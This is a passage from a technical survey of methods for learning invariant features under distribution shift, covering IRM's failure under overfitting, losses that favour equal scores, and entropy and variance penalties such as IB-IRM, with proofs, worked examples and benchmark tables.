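where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. If $w \cdot \mu_s$ is at least as large as $w \cdot \mu_c$, both positive, the numerator is zero or negative at $\theta = -1$, and the worst-case error is at least one half. The proof shows that this happens to every rule that separates the data with the required margin.

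The first step is to restrict attention to classifiers that are weighted sums of the training examples, $w = \sum_i \beta_i y_i x_i$. The signals point in random directions in a space with far more dimensions than examples, so any part of $w$ outside the span of the training inputs is nearly orthogonal to both signals and hardly affects the predictions. Noise vectors in high dimensions are also nearly orthogonal to each other, so an example gets a clear positive score mainly through its own term. A classifier that meets the margin requirement must therefore give substantial total weight to the examples from the first environment, and since $\theta_1 = 1$, each of them contains the full spurious signal.

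The simplest such rule weights all examples equally. With $N_1 = 800$, $N_2 = 100$, $\theta_1 = 1$, $\theta_2 = 0$ and a spurious signal twice as long as the core signal, $w \cdot \mu_s$ is about $4 \times 800/900 = 3.6$ times $w \cdot \mu_c$. A rule could lower this ratio by relying more on the second environment, but the margin requirement limits how far it can go. A lower bound on the ratio grows roughly like

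$$\frac{\|\mu_s\|^2}{\|\mu_c\|^2} \cdot \frac{N_1 \gamma}{\sqrt{N_2}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the margin divided by the typical length of a noise vector. The problem is therefore worst when one environment has few examples or the rule demands a large margin.

The remedy applies the penalty only at a stage where the model cannot memorise. It splits each environment's data in half. It uses the first half to compute one classifier per environment, $w_1$ and $w_2$, each the average of the examples multiplied by their labels. It uses the second half to set only two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$, in the combined classifier $v_1 w_1 + v_2 w_2$. The constraint is that examples of the positive class have the same average score in both environments, which with unlimited data means $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2 = 0$. For $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}$, the solution is $v_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $v_2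 = 1$, which cancels the spurious signals and adds the core signals together.

Wald and colleagues tested this in simulations with the sample sizes above, comparing ERM, IRMv1 and four other invariance methods as the number of dimensions $d$ grew. In low dimensions, the invariance methods had much better worst-case accuracy than ERM. Once $d$ was large enough for all of them to fit the training data perfectly, their advantage shrank, and IRMv1 became almost identical to ERM. The two-stage method did not fit the data perfectly and still found robust classifiers.

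They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. They trained a linear classifier on between 50 and 2,500 random features computed from the output of a fixed image network. Instead of IRMv1, they used a penalty on the difference in the rate of missed water birds between the two backgrounds. The penalty worked with few features but stopped working at around 1,000, where the classifier began to fit all 4,795 training pictures. In the two-stage version, adding the penalty reduced this difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

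Large neural networks can usually fit their training data perfectly, so adding an invariance penalty to their training loss does not by itself make them invariant. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, and it does not apply to a model whose training stops before it fits every example. Still, it suggests computing the penalty on data that the model has not fitted.

Other studies suggest that a low training penalty is a poor guide to test performance. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) compares variants of IRM on coloured digits over the last 50 passes through the data. The variants reached similarly low penalties in training but differed clearly at test. According to *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024), overfitting with too little data also motivated Bayesian IRM, which accounts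 for uncertainty about each environment's best classifier instead of relying on a single estimate.

Even unlimited data would not entirely solve the problem for non-linear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that matches the optimal invariant predictor on nearly all training inputs and the ERM solution on all other inputs. These other inputs are so rare in training that they add almost nothing to the penalty. In a test environment that differs enough from the training ones, however, they make up nearly all inputs, so the predictor behaves like ERM.

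### Losses that favour equal scores

If rewarding ever larger scores causes the problem, a different loss might fix it without any invariance penalty. Puli and colleagues tested this idea with the losses mentioned earlier, which push all scores towards the same value. This discourages use of the shortcut, which gives higher scores to the majority than to the exceptions. Each loss falls as $m = ys$ rises to a certain value and increases beyond it:

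- The damped loss replaces $m$ in the logistic loss by $m\,(1 - \rho(m/T))$, where $\rho$ is the logistic function from before and $T$ sets the scale. This quantity is largest at $m = 1.28\,T$.
- The stitched loss equals the logistic loss up to a threshold $u$. Above it, the loss treats a score of $m$ like a score of $2u - m$.
- The log penalty adds $\lambda \log(1 + s^2)$ to the logistic loss.
- Spectral decoupling, an existing method, adds $\lambda s^2$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the best common value of $m$ is about 1.18.

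At $T = 1$, the damped loss contains $m/(1+e^m)$, the same quantity that IRMv1 squares in the example with equal scores. IRMv1 shrinks this quantity, which drives scores towards zero or infinity, whereas the damped loss maximises it, which holds scores near 1.28.

Puli and colleagues evaluated the losses on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and gender is the shortcut. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the shortcut. They divided each test set into groups by label and shortcut and measured accuracy in the worst-performing group. The comparison included two methods that first train an ordinary model and use it to guess which examples go against the shortcut. Just Train Twice then gives these examples more weight, while Correct-n-Contrast trains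 the model to represent examples of the same class similarly.

The first number in each table cell is the worst-group accuracy (%) when the researchers tuned the method using group labels, and the second is the accuracy when they tuned it using class labels alone.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
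| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Log penalty | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Damped loss | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| Stitched loss | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

All four losses beat ERM everywhere, and without group labels they also beat both two-stage methods everywhere. They take no longer to train than ERM, at about 20 minutes per pass through CelebA, compared with 80 for Just Train Twice and 180 for Correct-n-Contrast. The figures are averages of only two runs, though, and ERM's result on CelebA had a standard deviation of 9.4 points.

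None of these losses uses information about environments, so the improvement shows that part of ERM's failure on these datasets is not caused by lacking that information. Changing how the loss treats large scores can correct that part. The comparison does not include IRM, so it does not show whether adding an invariance penalty to these losses would improve the results further.

ERM's sensitivity to its settings also fits this explanation. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points across learning rates and weight decay strengths. The best model came from a run with a high learning rate and strong weight decay, after 13 passes through the data, when the loss was about 0.4 for both the majority and the exceptions. That loss corresponds to a score of only about 0.7. Puli and colleagues argue that such settings make training unstable enough to stop the scores from growing.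 They used Adam, and *Watch Your Step* (2026) reports that Adam's preference for large margins depends on the learning-rate schedule.

Still, success with these losses does not prove that margin maximisation is the only cause. Spectral decoupling was proposed for a different reason, that a feature learned early leaves too little gradient for the others. Even with the best loss, the model misclassifies about a fifth of the worst Waterbirds group. The proof that equal scores isolate the stable feature also does not cover large networks. A large network can give all training examples the same score in many ways, some of which use the shortcut, and weight decay or some other preference then determines which one it learns. When the shortcut has no exceptions in training, requiring equal scores does not favour the shape over the background, because both can produce equal scores equally well.

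Lim and colleagues confirmed their result for linear models in experiments with small networks. Strong spectral decoupling led to the same boundary as the squared loss, and this boundary still tilted towards the shortcut when the clusters were wide. They also used a patch in the corner of digit images as a shortcut and enlarged it from one pixel to seven by seven. The larger the patch, the more closely the shortcut matched the patterns that the network learns fastest.

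### What better methods would still need

Another way to break a shortcut is to edit training examples so that the shortcut no longer matches the label. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) analyses what happens when the edits cover only some shortcuts and an imperfect check accepts some faulty edits. Enough faulty examples can make it impossible to fit the data using only the core feature and the covered shortcuts. If the uncovered shortcuts still match every label, the max-margin classifier uses only them and has zero accuracy on test examples where they are all reversed. Since these data are separable, Wald and colleagues' argument implies that IRMv1 with vanishing weight decay leads to the same classifier. Unlike the penalty, a genuine training example in which an uncovered shortcut is reversed can restore a positive weight on the core feature.

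Differences between environments help more in problems where the invariant features do not separate the classes. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study a model with normally distributed inputs and a numerical label that is a noisy linear function of the invariant features. Let $k$ be the number of invariant dimensions out of $d$, let $E$ be the number of environments, and let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between environments in the average of a spurious feature. If the differences between environments also affect every spurious direction, the number of examples needed per environment to find the invariant directions grows in proportion to

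$$\frac{k\,(d-k)}{E\,\Delta^2}.$$

Doubling the number of environments halves this requirement, and doubling the difference between them divides it by four. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. If the environments do not differ in their spurious features at all, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the invariant directions.

Even when the data contain enough information to identify an invariant direction, a practical algorithm may not be able to find it. Zhou and colleagues also constructed problems with a single invariant direction and as few as two environments. A search through all candidate directions finds the right one from a moderate number of examples, but its running time grows exponentially. Any fast algorithm that found the direction from the same data would also solve a sparse-recovery problem, which involves finding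 a hidden pattern in only a few of many variables. The theorem assumes that this problem is intractable. Known results in complexity theory make the assumption plausible but do not prove it. The theorem covers specially constructed cases, and unlike Wald and colleagues' theorem, it applies whether or not the algorithm fits its training data perfectly.

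## How a penalty on entropy removes spurious features

Among classifiers that fit the training data equally well, those that use the background usually have more varied outputs. Choosing the classifier with the lowest output entropy can therefore exclude them, even when the invariance constraint does not. Ahuja and colleagues built a training method on this idea and proved that the method succeeds in a setting where ERM and IRM fail. In practice they penalise variance instead of entropy, and in simple examples the variance penalty works for a different reason.

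### The information bottleneck

In 2000, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced the information bottleneck principle, which is that a representation should keep what the input reveals about the label and discard as much of the rest as possible. The mutual information $I(X; Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much information about the input $X$ the representation $Z = \Phi(X)$ keeps. If $Z$ is discrete and the same input always gives the same representation, $H(Z \mid X)$ is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the representation, $H(Z)$.

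We measure entropy in nats, which use natural logarithms. In the four-point example at $p = 0.9$, the animal's shape has two equally likely values, so its entropy is one bit, or $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats. Once the shape is known, the background adds $-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.33$ nats.

| Features kept | Entropy (nats) | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 1.02 | 0 |
| Shape only | 0.69 | 0 |
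| Background only | 0.69 | 10% |
| None | 0 | 50% |

Neither ERM nor IRM favours the second row over the first. If we require zero error and then minimise entropy, only the shape remains.

Ahuja and colleagues combine this rule with the invariance constraint in a method called IB-IRM:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} H^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad \bar{R}(w \circ \Phi) \le r^{\text{th}} \;\text{ and } w \text{ is optimal for } \Phi \text{ in every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}.$$

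Here $H^e(w \circ \Phi)$ is the entropy of the score in environment $e$, $\bar{R}(w \circ \Phi)$ is the risk averaged over the training environments, and $r^{\text{th}}$ is the highest average risk allowed. IB-IRM selects the invariant predictor with the least entropy among those that meet this risk limit. IB-ERM is the same method without the invariance constraint.

The objective uses the entropy of the score, so it can distinguish between classifiers within the wedge of error-free solutions. With weights $(1, 0.8)$, the score is $\pm 1.8$ with probability 0.45 each and $\pm 0.2$ with probability 0.05 each, which gives an entropy of 1.02. Weights of $(1, 0.001)$ give the same entropy, because Shannon entropy does not depend on how far apart the values are. Within the wedge, only the direction $(1, 0)$ has the lower entropy of 0.69.

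The entropy penalty also works when the input mixes shape and background, since the entropy depends only on the distribution of the score. A penalty that favours few non-zero weights may not work in this case because, as Ahuja and colleagues point out, a classifier that uses a single feature may need many non-zero weights after the mixing.

The limit on risk matters as much as the entropy penalty. With a loose limit, a classifier that uses only the background would do as well on entropy as one that uses only the shape, and a constant output would do better than both. Compression can even favour the spurious feature if it is simpler. *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck* (2024) notes this problem for coloured digits, where colour has lower entropy than shape.

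### The guarantee for fully informative features

The theorem uses the earlier linear classification model, where labels flip with probability $q$, and adds an assumption about how the spurious features arise in training:

$$Z^e_{\text{spu}} = A\,Z^e_{\text{inv}} + W^e.$$

The matrix $A$ is the same in every training environment. The noise $W^e$ is bounded, has mean zero and is independent of the invariant features, but its distribution may differ between environments. If the invariant features also satisfy support overlap and $r^{\text{th}} = q$, every solution of IB-IRM or IB-ERM under the 0-1 loss solves the worst-case problem, in which the spurious features can take any values at test time.

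The proof shows that any accurate classifier that uses the background has a competitor that makes the same training predictions with less entropy. For example, let $x_{\text{inv}} = \pm 1$ and $x_{\text{spu}} = 0.5\,x_{\text{inv}} + W$, where $W$ is $0.5$ or $-0.5$ with equal probability. Training cows then stand on grass ($1$) or mixed ground ($0$), and camels on mixed ground or sand ($-1$). The argument has five steps:

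1. Separate the noise. A classifier with weights $\phi_{\text{inv}}$ and $\phi_{\text{spu}} \neq 0$ has the score $s = s' + V$, where $s' = (\phi_{\text{inv}} + \phi_{\text{spu}}A) \cdot Z_{\text{inv}}$ and $V = \phi_{\text{spu}} \cdot W$. In the example, weights $(1, 0.8)$ give $s = 1.4\,x_{\text{inv}} + 0.8\,W$. The part $s'$ is itself the score of a classifier, with weights $(1.4, 0)$, that ignores the background.
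2. Check the predictions. A classifier that disagrees with the labelling rule with probability $\theta$ has an error of $q + \theta(1 - 2q)$. An error of $q$ therefore requires agreement on all training inputs, apart from a set of probability zero. For a given animal, $s$ must have the correct sign whatever value the noise takes. Averaging $s$ over the noise gives $s'$, because the noise has mean zero, so $s'$ has the correct sign too.
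3. Compare the entropies. Since $V$ is independent of $s'$, we have $H(s' + V) \ge H(s' + V \mid V) = H(s')$. The two sides could be equal only if the sum were independent of $V$. But when the sum takes its largest possible value, $V$ must also be at its largest, so the inequality is strict. In the example, $s$ has four equally likely values and an entropy of 1.39 nats, while $s'$ has two values and an entropy of 0.69.
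4. Check the constraints. The classifier with score $s'$ has an error of $q$ in every training environment. No classifier can do better, so it satisfies both the limit on risk and the invariance constraint. Hence the original classifier was not a solution, and every solution has $\phi_{\text{spu}} = 0$.
5. Move to the test data. A solution uses only invariant features and agrees with the labelling rule on all their training values. By support overlap, it agrees on all their test values as well.

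Each assumption has a specific role:

| Assumption | Role in the proof |
|---|---|
| Fully informative invariant features and $q < \tfrac{1}{2}$ | Makes $q$ the lowest possible error everywhere |
| Same $A$ in all training environments | Lets one replacement classifier serve all of them |
| $W^e$ has mean zero | Keeps the predictions the same when the noise disappears |
| $W^e$ is independent of $Z^e_{\text{inv}}$ | Ensures that the noise cannot lower the entropy |
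| Bounded features and non-constant noise | Make the increase in entropy strict |
| Support overlap of the invariant features | Extends the result to test data |
| Strict separation of the classes | Shows that ERM and IRM fail |

The invariance constraint is redundant here because low training error already implies it. IB-ERM therefore has the same guarantee as IB-IRM when the invariant features are fully informative. Ahuja and colleagues also extend the argument to more than two classes and to mixing maps $S$ from which only the invariant features can be recovered.

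### Where the guarantee stops

The four-point example satisfies the theorem's assumption about the noise only at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$. In the example, the background comes from randomly flipping the sign of the shape, not from adding independent noise to it. At $p = 0.9$, the remainder $x_{\text{spu}} - 0.8\,x_{\text{inv}}$ is $0.2$ or $-1.8$ for a cow but $-0.2$ or $1.8$ for a camel, so it depends on the shape. The direct calculation of the entropies covers this case instead.

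An entropy penalty can remove the background only if the background contains some noise. At $p = 1$, where every training cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, shape and background together have an entropy of 0.69, the same as either alone, so using both adds no penalty. The same can happen with several background features if their noise cancels. If one has noise $U$ and another $-U$, their sum is an exact multiple of the shape in training. For discrete features, the theorem requires only that each component of the noise take at least two values, which does not exclude this case. The noise must vary in every weighted combination of the spurious features.

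When features are continuous, shrinking all the scores lowers their differential entropy without limit but leaves every prediction, and so the 0-1 loss, unchanged. Ahuja and colleagues therefore add a little independent noise to the score and set a minimum length for the weight vector. But the replacement classifier in the proof can have a weight vector shorter than this minimum, and the proof does not cover that case.

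Suppose the shape value is spread evenly between 1 and 2 for cows and between $-2$ and $-1$ for camels, and let $x_{\text{spu}} = x_{\text{inv}} + W$, with $W$ spread evenly between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. Suppose also that the weights must have length at least 1. The weights $(1, 0)$ give an entropy of $\ln 2 = 0.69$. The weights $(0.8, -0.6)$ also separate the training data, but their score is $0.2\,x_{\text{inv}} - 0.6\,W$, which has an entropy of at most $-0.45$. Under the minimum-length rule, entropy is therefore lower for a classifier that uses the background to cancel most of the shape's contribution than for one that uses the shape alone. Requiring $ys \ge 1$ for every training example would fix the argument, because if $s$ meets this condition for every value of the noise, so does its average $s'$.

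### Why practice uses variance

To minimise differential entropy directly, training would have to estimate the probability density of the scores at each step. Variance is much easier to compute, and it limits the entropy from above. Among all continuous variables with variance $\sigma^2$, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, so

$$h \le \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\,\sigma^2).$$

The practical objective of Ahuja and colleagues adds a variance term to IRMv1:

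$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \big\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1.0} R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2 + \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) \Big].$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives IB-ERM, and setting $\gamma = 0$ gives IRMv1. The penalty uses the variance of the pooled data, which avoids computing a variance for each environment. In the experiments on coloured digits, the penalty was much more effective when applied to the layer before the output than to the output.

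A low variance implies a low differential entropy, but the reverse is false. Scores that cluster tightly around $-100$ and $100$ have low entropy and a variance of about 10,000. In the four-point example the variance of the score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = w_{\text{inv}}^2 + w_{\text{spu}}^2 + 2(2p-1)\,w_{\text{inv}}w_{\text{spu}},$$

and at $p = 0.9$ it ranks classifiers quite differently from the entropy:

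| Weights | Entropy (nats) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| $(1, 0.2)$ | 1.02 | 1.36 |
| $(1, 0.8)$ | 1.02 | 2.92 |
| $(1, -0.8)$ | 1.02 | 0.36 |
| $(0.5, 0)$ | 0.69 | 0.25 |

Shrinking the scores lowers the variance but leaves the entropy unchanged. The variance also grows smoothly with a positive spurious weight, which suits gradient descent, whereas the entropy jumps as soon as the weight differs from zero. But for a fixed invariant weight of 1, the variance is lowest at $w_{\text{spu}} = -0.8$, so minimising it alone would make the classifier treat grass as evidence for a camel. The classification loss has to counteract this.

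### What the variance penalty does to the weights

Under the exponential loss the two forces balance exactly. The classes are equally common, so the average score is zero and the variance is the average squared score. Let $m_+ = w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}}$ be the value of $ys$ on the majority pictures, and $m_- = w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{spu}}$ its value on the minority pictures. The IB-ERM objective is then

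$$p\,\big(e^{-m_+} + \gamma m_+^2\big) + (1-p)\,\big(e^{-m_-} + \gamma m_-^2\big).$$

The two brackets contain the same function, and we can choose $m_+$ and $m_-$ independently. Each bracket is smallest where its derivative $-e^{-m} + 2\gamma m$ is zero, which gives

$$m\,e^m = \frac{1}{2\gamma}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = W_0\!\left(\frac{1}{2\gamma}\right).$$

The Lambert function $W_0$ is the inverse of $m e^m$ for non-negative $m$. Since $m_+$ and $m_-$ are equal at the minimum, the spurious weight is exactly 0 and the invariant weight is $W_0(1/(2\gamma))$, which is about 0.515 at $\gamma = 0.58$ and 2.86 at $\gamma = 0.01$. Neither weight depends on $p$, as long as both kinds of picture occur.

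The penalty therefore removes the background here by giving every picture the same target score, and differences in entropy do not contribute. With balanced classes it is the same as spectral decoupling, and it has the weakness of other methods that favour equal scores. In the earlier example where $x_{\text{inv}}$ is $y$ or $3y$, the best weights at $p = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.58$ are about $(0.156, 0.164)$, which mislabel the less recognisable cows on sand. A weaker penalty of $\gamma = 0.01$ gives $(1.16, 0.64)$, which labels all training pictures correctly but still relies on the background. Minimising the actual entropy subject to zero error would select the shape alone in this example, so the failure comes from substituting variance for entropy.

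Differences in scale are less of a problem than with weight decay, because the penalty acts on the scores instead of the weights. If $x_{\text{inv}} = 0.01\,y$ and the background is $\pm 1$, the minimum still has zero spurious weight, and the invariant weight rises to 51.5. Gradient descent is still slow to reach this minimum. At $p = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 0.58$, it takes about 17,000 units of time to label the minority pictures correctly, compared with 77,000 without the penalty.

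### Faster learning

In the four-point example, ERM would eventually reach the same direction as IB-ERM, so the benefit of the penalty is speed. Ahuja and colleagues proved that gradient flow on the IB-ERM objective with exponential loss reduces $|w_{\text{spu}}/w_{\text{inv}}|$ to $\epsilon$ within the time

$$T = \frac{W_0\!\big(\tfrac{1}{2\gamma}\big)}{2(1-p)\,\epsilon}.$$

For ERM, the ratio at that time is still at least

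$$\frac{\ln\frac{1+2p}{3-2p}}{\ln(1+T)}.$$

In their example, with $p = 0.9$, $\gamma = 0.58$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the ratio is at most 0.001 for IB-ERM and at least 0.09 for ERM. With these values, $T$ is about 2,600, and the exact ERM solution from the earlier section gives a ratio of 0.15 at that time.

The theorem greatly understates how fast IB-ERM learns. Unlike ERM's weights, the penalised weights have a finite target, and close to it the remaining distance shrinks exponentially. Solving the equations numerically for the same $p$ and $\gamma$ gives these ratios:

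| Time | ERM | IB-ERM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.0004 |

IB-ERM needs only about 17 units of time to reach 0.001. But its loss stays at about 0.60 instead of tending to zero, because the penalty holds every score at 0.515. The higher loss does not affect accuracy in the example.

The speed also depends on the share of minority pictures in the data, $1-p$. Because $m_-$ approaches its target at a rate proportional to this share, the learning time grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1.

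The theorem does not cover the variance and IRMv1 penalties together. At zero spurious weight, all pictures have the same value of $ys$, so the IRMv1 penalty is the same in every environment and does not push the weights towards the background. The combined objective therefore still has a stationary point at zero spurious weight, but the IRMv1 penalty is not convex, so training is not guaranteed to reach it. Ahuja and colleagues studied the combination only in experiments.

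### Conditional entropy

*Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) penalises the representation's entropy within each class, $H(Z \mid Y)$, instead of its total entropy. In the four-point example at $p = 0.9$, the shape and the background have equal total entropies, but their conditional entropies are 0 and 0.33 respectively. Conditional entropy therefore distinguishes the two features without any limit on the error. A constant representation also has a conditional entropy of 0, so the method still needs a classification loss.

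Their proof assumes that the learned representation is a weighted sum $Z = a Z_{\text{inv}} + b Z_{\text{spu}}$, that the two features are independent within each class, and that $Z$ and both features have variance 1 there. It follows that $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. A standard inequality for the entropy of such sums then gives

$$H(Z \mid Y) \;\ge\; H(Z_{\text{inv}} \mid Y) + b^2\big[H(Z_{\text{spu}} \mid Y) - H(Z_{\text{inv}} \mid Y)\big].$$

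If the invariant feature has the lower conditional entropy, the bracket is positive, and the conditional entropy is lowest at $b = 0$. For example, if the bracket is 0.5 nats and $b^2 = 0.4$, the background adds at least 0.2 nats. The conclusion depends on this order of the entropies, which Nguyen and colleagues have to assume. The theorem of Ahuja and colleagues doesn't need this assumption, because it compares a classifier with its own noise-free part rather than one feature with another. The two sets of assumptions also differ in other ways. The four-point example violates those of Nguyen and colleagues, because the shape has no variance within a class.

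In training, Nguyen and colleagues add the conditional entropy to the IRMv1 objective. Since

$$H(Z \mid Y) = H(Z) + H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y)$$

and $H(Y)$ is fixed, this amounts to IB-IRM with an extra term $H(Y \mid Z)$ for the uncertainty that remains about the label. The log-loss of any classifier that predicts $Y$ from $Z$ is an upper bound on that term, so minimising it resembles giving the classification loss more weight.

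### The invariant information bottleneck

Variational methods estimate mutual information by training auxiliary models. *Learning to Learn with Variational Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2020) had already used this approach to learn compressed representations from several environments. Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, apply it to the invariance condition as well:

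$$\max_\Phi \; I(Z; Y) - \lambda\, I(Y; D \mid Z) - \beta\, I(X; Z), \qquad Z = \Phi(X).$$

The variable $D$ identifies the environment. The three terms reward accuracy, penalise variation between environments and penalise complexity.

To estimate $I(Y; D \mid Z)$, the method trains two classifiers, one on $Z$ alone and one on both $Z$ and $D$. These classifiers can be non-linear, unlike the fixed multiplier in IRMv1. If knowing the environment lowers the loss, the relation between representation and label differs between environments. In the introductory example with two countries, a representation that keeps only the background has $I(Y; D \mid Z) \approx 0.010$ nats. But the test cannot exclude a representation that keeps both shape and background, because the shape already determines the label and the environment adds no information about it, so only the complexity term favours dropping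 the background.

For the complexity term, the method maps each input to a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ and penalises its divergence from a reference distribution. With a standard normal reference, the penalty per dimension is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. If $\sigma$ is fixed, only $\mu^2$ depends on the input, so the penalty favours small values of $\mu$, much like the variance penalty.

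Li and colleagues justify the complexity term on the grounds that adding a feature to a representation cannot reduce $I(X; Z)$. This explains why a smaller set of features is preferable to a larger set that contains it, but not which of two different features to keep. They prove that the label's average given the representation is the same in every environment when $I(Y; D \mid Z) = 0$, but they have no counterpart to the guarantee for IB-IRM. The evidence favouring their method over IB-IRM is therefore experimental, and includes higher accuracy on coloured digits.

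## What happens when the invariant features have higher entropy

An entropy penalty removes the background only if using the background makes the classifier's output more varied. If animals come in many shapes but each class always appears on the same background, the background has the lower entropy and the penalty favours the wrong feature. Deng and Jia proved a theorem about this situation, illustrated it with two counterexamples, and proposed having a person label artificially altered inputs as a remedy.

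### The failure theorem

The theorem uses the linear classification model from the earlier sections. The invariant features are bounded, strictly separate the classes and satisfy support overlap. There are two further conditions:

- Separability: in the space of the spurious features, one hyperplane has all the training cows on one side and all the training camels on the other, across all environments.
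- Entropy: $H(Z^e_{\text{inv}}) > H(Z^e_{\text{spu}})$ in every training environment $e$.

Under these conditions, ERM, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM all fail for every risk limit $r^{\text{th}}$. As before, failure means that some optimal solution makes avoidable errors at test time.

The proof is short. Suppose there is no label noise.

1. By separability, some classifier that uses only the spurious features has zero error in every training environment.
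2. No classifier can have a lower error, so this one satisfies both the invariance constraint under the 0-1 loss and any risk limit that can be met. It is therefore a solution of ERM and IRM.
3. Its representation $Z_{\text{spu}}$ has lower entropy than $Z_{\text{inv}}$, so IB-ERM and IB-IRM prefer it to the invariant features.
4. In a test environment that reverses the link between background and label, it is always wrong.

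Separability is enough to make ERM and IRM fail, regardless of entropy. It leaves their solution undetermined, because a classifier that relies on the background and one that uses only the animal's shape are both solutions. The entropy condition matters only for the bottleneck methods. When the shape has higher entropy than the background, these methods select the background, even with perfect optimisation.

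The third step compares the entropy of the background with that of the complete vector of invariant features, which is too crude a comparison when there are several invariant features. Suppose these features are the animal's shape $y = \pm 1$ and its size, which has four equally likely values and no influence on the label, so that their joint entropy is 3 bits. Let the background be $2y + W$, where $W$ is $0.5$ or $-0.5$ with equal probability. The background separates the classes and has an entropy of 2 bits, so both of Deng and Jia's conditions hold. But the example also meets the assumptions of the guarantee by Ahuja and colleagues, so IB-IRM succeeds. It keeps the shape, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and drops both the size and the background.

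The theorem therefore cannot hold as stated when there are several invariant features. The proof works if the background has lower entropy than every error-free representation built from invariant features. With a single invariant feature, as in both counterexamples, this condition is the same as the original one.

### First counterexample: a constant background in each environment

The guarantee of Ahuja and colleagues assumed that the background is a linear function of the invariant features plus independent noise, which gives the background the extra entropy. Deng and Jia's first counterexample reverses this relation:

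$$Z_{\text{inv}} = Z_{\text{spu}} + W.$$

Now the invariant feature has the extra entropy. The label is the sign of $Z_{\text{inv}}$, and the three environments are as follows:

| Environment | $Z_{\text{spu}}$ | $W$ | $Z_{\text{inv}}$ | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | $-2$ | $\pm 1$ | $-3$ or $-1$ | Camel |
| Training 2 | $2$ | $\pm 1$ | $1$ or $3$ | Cow |
| Test | $1$ | $\pm 2$ | $-1$ or $3$ | Camel or cow |

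Within each training environment, the background is constant and has zero entropy, while the invariant feature has an entropy of 1 bit. The sign of the background gives the correct label for every training picture, so IB-IRM selects the background. In the test environment the background is always positive, so the classifier labels every animal "cow". Half of the animals are camels, so its error is 0.5. Label noise would not change this error, because error rates of $q$ on cows and $1-q$ on camels average to 0.5.

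Support overlap holds here, since the two test values of the invariant feature both appear in training. But the example is also extreme, because each training environment contains only one class. A classifier that always predicts "camel" is optimal in the first environment, so the invariance constraint rules out little.

Adding the test environment to the training data would rule out a classifier that uses only the background, because it would be wrong on half of those pictures. But the bottleneck would still not remove the background completely. IB-IRM adds up the entropies within the environments, and a feature that is constant in each environment does not change them. The weights $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.5)$ on shape and background both give zero error and an entropy of 1 bit in each of the three environments. The entropy of the pooled scores does differ, at 1.92 bits for the first weights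 and 2.58 bits for the second.

### Second counterexample: six shapes and two backgrounds

In the second counterexample, both classes occur in every environment. The invariant feature is the earlier six-valued one, uniform on $\{-4, -3, -2, 2, 3, 4\}$, and its sign is the label. The background depends only on the label and the environment:

| Environment | Background of cows | Background of camels |
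|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | $1$ | $-1$ |
| Training 2 | $0.5$ | $-0.5$ |
| Test | $-1$ | $1$ |

In each environment, the invariant feature has an entropy of 2.58 bits and the background has an entropy of 1 bit. A classifier that uses the sign of the background makes no training errors. Any error-free classifier that gives weight to the invariant feature produces six different scores per environment, so its entropy is 2.58 bits. IB-ERM and IB-IRM select the classifier with lower entropy, so they use the background alone, and their test error is 1.

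The other methods behave differently. The table gives the weights each method assigns to the invariant and spurious features under exact optimisation, with labels coded as $\pm 1$ and no label noise. The results for the variance penalty use the exponential loss and $\gamma = 0.58$, as before.

| Method | Weights, example 1 | Test error | Weights, example 2 | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, largest margin | $(0.20, 0.40)$ | 50% | $(0.47, 0.12)$ | 0% |
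| ERM, squared loss | $(0, 0.50)$ | 50% | $(0.19, 0.51)$ | 33% |
| IRM, squared loss | $(0, 0.50)$ | 50% | $(0.31, 0)$ | 0% |
| IB-ERM, variance penalty | $(0, 0.26)$ | 50% | $(0.10, 0.26)$ | 33% |
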